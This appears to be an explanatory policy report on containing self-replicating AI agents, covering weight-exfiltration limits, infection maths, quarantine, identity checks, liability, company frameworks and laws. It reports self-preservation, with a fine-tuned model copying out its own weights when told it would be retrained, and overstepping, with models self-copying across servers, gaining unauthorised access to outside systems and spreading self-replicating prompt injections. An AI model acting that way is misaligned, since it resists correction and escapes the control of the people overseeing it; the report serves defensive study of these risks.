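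A developer can limit how much data leaves the servers that hold its models. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second produces about 3.5 gigabytes of text a day, so customers wouldn't notice a daily cap of 10 gigabytes per server. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte weight file out of one server would take 100 days. Someone who controlled 100 servers could send a different piece from each and finish in a day, so the developer would also have to watch its total traffic.

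These protections have to stop the model itself as well as thieves. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

Containment can disrupt developers' own work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted network access and permissions across its research systems, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency of these measures partly to the Hugging Face attack.

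Better security does nothing about models that anyone can download, or about agents that copy only their harness.

### Training models not to spread

Developers can train models to refuse to copy themselves, but the refusals are unreliable. In the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, none of the 114 runs against the second, and 78% of runs against the third. Further training can remove refusals, so this measure works best for models that stay on their developer's servers.

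Training may work better against text that spreads from agent to agent. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. GPT-Red found instructions that make an agent copy them into its own emails and files. OpenAI saw this only in simulations, and its examples show one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents. OpenAI has since made self-reproduction one of GPT-Red's explicit goals in training, so that future models learn to resist such instructions.

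Earlier training against GPT-Red seems to have helped models resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions that an agent mistakes for legitimate ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. In the AgentWorm study, each infected agent at first infected about 4.2 others per cycle. A sixfold reduction would cut that to 0.7, and the outbreak would die out. But if each agent contacted twice as many others, the number would be 1.4 and the infection would still spread.

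The benchmark used different attacks, so the same reduction might not apply. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. But an outbreak will still die out if each infected agent infects fewer than one other on average.

Companies that use agents can help by reducing how many other agents each one reaches. Cross recommends human approval before an agent sends bulk messages or overwrites shared files. This takes employees' time, and it will fail if they approve requests without reading them.

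### Human control over every copy

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want all AI reproduction to stay under complete, central human control. One way would be to require a person's permit for each new copy and have cloud companies refuse to run copies without one. If each agent could copy itself only once in its lifetime, only the newest copy in a lineage could make another, so the number of copies could rise steadily but not exponentially.

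Spread is easy to prevent inside one company. The owner of a cluster can set a maximum number of agent copies, which would have prevented the excess copying in the tests by Zhang and colleagues with almost no downside. But businesses that run thousands of agents in parallel would need a high maximum, and would have to make sure that none of those agents started copies elsewhere.

Worldwide control would be far harder. No authority has the power to license every copy, and anyone with an open-weight model and a suitable computer can run one without a cloud company. An authority with that power could also abuse it. By the researchers' own argument, imperfect control favours the variants best at evading it. A narrower rule might win more support, since even Boudry, who rejects much of their reasoning, favours a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

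### Should developers limit open-weight releases?

The main argument for limiting the release of model weights is that a release is permanent, and the developer can't monitor what people do with the weights afterwards. Anyone could download the models that copied their own weights in the Palisade tests.

Open weights, however, let people use a model without sending their data to a large company or depending on its prices. They also make safety research possible. Most of the self-copying experiments by the Fudan, Palisade and Toronto-led teams needed models whose weights the researchers could move. If only a few companies could hold capable models, they would gain a great deal of power, and defenders elsewhere would have weaker tools.

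Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), an article on a partisan site, accuses Anthropic of building a case against Chinese competitors. GLM-5.2, the model that spread across Anthropic's simulated devices, comes from the Beijing company Z.ai. The article also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and says Anthropic wants mandatory safety testing and controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic stands to gain from restrictions on its rivals, but Palisade and the Toronto-led team reached similar conclusions about open-weight models in their own experiments.

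No model in Anthropic's October 2026 study was both small enough and capable enough to spread among household devices by itself. Developers could delay this kind of spread by withholding the first model that meets both conditions, but developers in every country with strong models would have to do so. Once someone released such a model, later limits could only prevent the release of more capable ones.

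Testing each model for self-copying before its release would be a cheaper first step than a general limit. Two H100 processors rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so 50 two-hour runs would cost $500 to $800. A model that failed every run might still succeed with a better harness or further training, so the test should include both. Small developers would find the testing harder to afford, because it requires skilled staff as well as processors.

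### Quarantine by internet providers

Internet providers can quarantine infected homes by disconnecting them, and a randomised trial shows that this works. Anthropic's researchers recommend using quarantine against AI agents on household devices. NDTV reports the researchers' figures for Mirai, malware that hijacks devices such as cameras and routers, which show that quarantine cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers.

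The figures come from *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), which reports a trial with a European internet provider. The researchers randomly divided 123 infected customers into three groups. The provider blocked most internet access for the first group and showed them instructions for cleaning their devices. It only emailed the second group, and told the third nothing for two weeks.

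| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email had no detectable effect, and only half of the recipients interviewed remembered getting it. Quarantine had an effect, but because the groups were small, its true advantage over no notice could be anywhere from about 3 to 33 percentage points.

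Averaged over the 14 days, the results correspond to removal rates of about 0.10 a day without notice and 0.18 with quarantine. At the higher rate, a lineage with a spawn rate of 0.15 a day would shrink instead of growing, but one with a spawn rate of 0.3 would still grow.

An AI agent that saved itself to permanent storage might be harder to clear than Mirai, because it would survive a restart, which removes Mirai from most devices. Reinfection is harder to predict. In the laboratory, most vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within an hour, but only 5% of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier became infected again in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

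Quarantine also depends on detection. The provider relied on outside reports that included only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers' best sensors detected each day. Mirai was fairly easy to spot because it constantly scanned the internet in a recognisable way.

Quarantine burdens both customers and providers. About half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk, and nearly a fifth in the earlier group said they couldn't work. A provider pays for extra staff and may lose angry customers, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere whom the infected devices would have attacked. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks.

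*Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021), a larger study covering 342 internet providers in 83 countries, supports general clean-up work. Providers in the top quarter for reducing other malware on household devices had 48% lower Mirai infection rates than those in the bottom quarter. The difference was 29% when providers were ranked on reducing malware on ordinary computers. The study was observational, so the better providers may also have had more careful customers.

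### Detection, disclosure and cooperation

An agent that copies its weights has to choose between speed and stealth because large transfers can expose it, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. But the agents that Air and colleagues tested moved files in several ways and set up each copy differently, so a detector looking for one fixed pattern would miss many of them.

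Cloud companies could catch more copies by sharing what they find. If a lineage has copies at ten companies, and each company has a 10% chance of noticing its own copy in a given week, there is a 65% chance that at least one does. If that company tells the other nine what to look for, they can search their own servers. Without sharing, the chance that all ten notice in the same week is one in ten billion. Sharing works only if the copies have something recognisable in common, and companies may hesitate to reveal information about their customers.

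Cooperation between states would help when an agent's copies cross borders, because investigators could request a shutdown under an existing agreement instead of starting a new legal case in each country. But cooperation may not be enough. Many machines stayed infected with the Conficker worm even after an industry group cut off its makers.

Disclosure by one company can prompt others to look for the same problem. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

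That search also shows the limits of self-review. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 records of its models' work but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Its staff found those records in August while preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer whose request thus helped uncover a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic then widened its search to some 481 million records.

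### Fewer easy targets

Secure default settings reduce the number of devices an agent can enter. NDTV reports that Anthropic's researchers point to the United Kingdom, where default passwords on household devices are now illegal. Manufacturers bear most of the cost and may pass it on to buyers.

Such rules work slowly because they affect only new devices. A lineage with a reproduction number of three stops growing when two-thirds of its suitable machines are gone. If owners replace a fifth of their devices each year, and every new device is secure, that takes about five years. If quarantine also raises the removal rate from 0.10 to 0.18, the lineage stops growing when 40% of the machines are gone, which takes a little over two years.

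Some evidence weighs against relying on this measure alone. Noroozian and colleagues found that when providers and their customers closed network entrances that Mirai commonly used, infections didn't fall significantly. An adaptable agent could switch to another weakness. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Michael Bailey, who co-wrote a major study of Mirai, says malware authors have always had to do some work for each new type of device. He expects AI to take over that work, which would change the economics between attackers and defenders more than it would create new kinds of attack.

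### Identity checks for customers and agents

Cloud and payment companies could make it harder for agents to run on rented servers by checking who their customers are. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server purchases and requiring proof that a human is involved in sensitive transactions. The trials of self-supporting agents suggest that such checks work against an agent acting alone, but a human partner can pass them on its behalf.

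Checks on cloud customers could burden many innocent people. If a cloud company had a million new customers a year and ten were unauthorised agents, a check that catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would flag about 10,000 people and probably all ten agents. People without standard identity documents would probably suffer most. The company could reduce the harm by checking only customers who rent enough processors to run a capable model.

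Some agents would avoid the checks by stealing access to existing accounts, a possibility Anthropic raised, according to TechRadar. A company would then have to notice a sudden change in how an established customer's account was used.

An identifier could link each agent to a registered owner, as a number plate does for a car. Companies could then trace harmful behaviour to the owner and tell them to stop the agent. A rogue agent wouldn't register, so identifiers would help only if suppliers refused to serve unregistered agents. Registration would also let governments and companies track what lawful users do with their agents.

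### A person or company behind each agent

Liability gives developers and operators a reason to prevent spread. Courts don't treat AI systems as legal persons, so claims are brought against the people who build or run them. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in Florida in which a judge let a lawsuit proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Deciding who is responsible is much harder when an agent has changed its own code and made copies of itself, or when its developer released it anonymously.

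Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, so that courts could fine them or require them to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that full legal personhood could let people escape blame for agents they released. They therefore want anyone who materially enables or benefits from a release to remain liable, especially if required safeguards are missing.

A bond for each copy would also slow lawful growth. An agent with a surplus of $20 a day needs 60 days to save the $1,200 that a copy costs in the earlier example. Adding a $5,000 bond would raise that to 310 days. The bond could also keep a small business from using several agents, and it wouldn't affect agents on stolen servers.

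### Why did AI companies drop their replication thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI once treated autonomous replication as a capability that required stronger safeguards, but both have since relaxed that requirement. Such requirements mattered because Anthropic promised in its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

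According to Air and colleagues, replication at first triggered a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.0, from October 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and version 3.0, from February 2026, left it out of the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic (2026) said it was updating the policy to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. These general reasons don't explain why replication should be removed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, includes rules for risk reports and their external review.

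In April 2025, OpenAI moved replication from its tracked categories, which can hold up a release, to its research categories. OpenAI said the research categories could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to The Decoder, those criteria require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is doomed to fail, especially with autonomous replication. The case for tracking replication has since grown stronger, because researchers have measured self-copying step by step. A lineage that had spread widely might also be impossible to remove completely. Replication therefore seems to meet the criteria of being measurable and irreversible, though how severe the harm would be is still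 disputed.

OpenAI may still change its position, as eWeek reported in August 2026 that the company was preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has risk tiers for loss of control and procedures for reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders.

### What do the laws cover?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers loss of control but doesn't mention self-replication. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Such evasion counts as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

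California requires developers to report a loss of control within 15 days if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk. Developers might therefore not have to report an agent that copied itself onto 1,000 servers without hurting anyone, even though that would be the best time to stop it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach but shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

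The European Union's rules are more explicit. The introduction to its AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the possible systemic risks. The accompanying voluntary code of practice requires signatories to assess loss of control and treats the ability to self-replicate as a possible source of risk. Signatories have five days to report a serious security breach in which a model copies its own weights out of their systems.

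These laws focus on developers of very large models, but the models best suited to captured devices are small. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10²⁵, less than a fifth of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token. SB 53 would therefore probably not cover a model the size of the one that copied itself across four countries in the Palisade test, or a person who downloaded it and deliberately set it loose.
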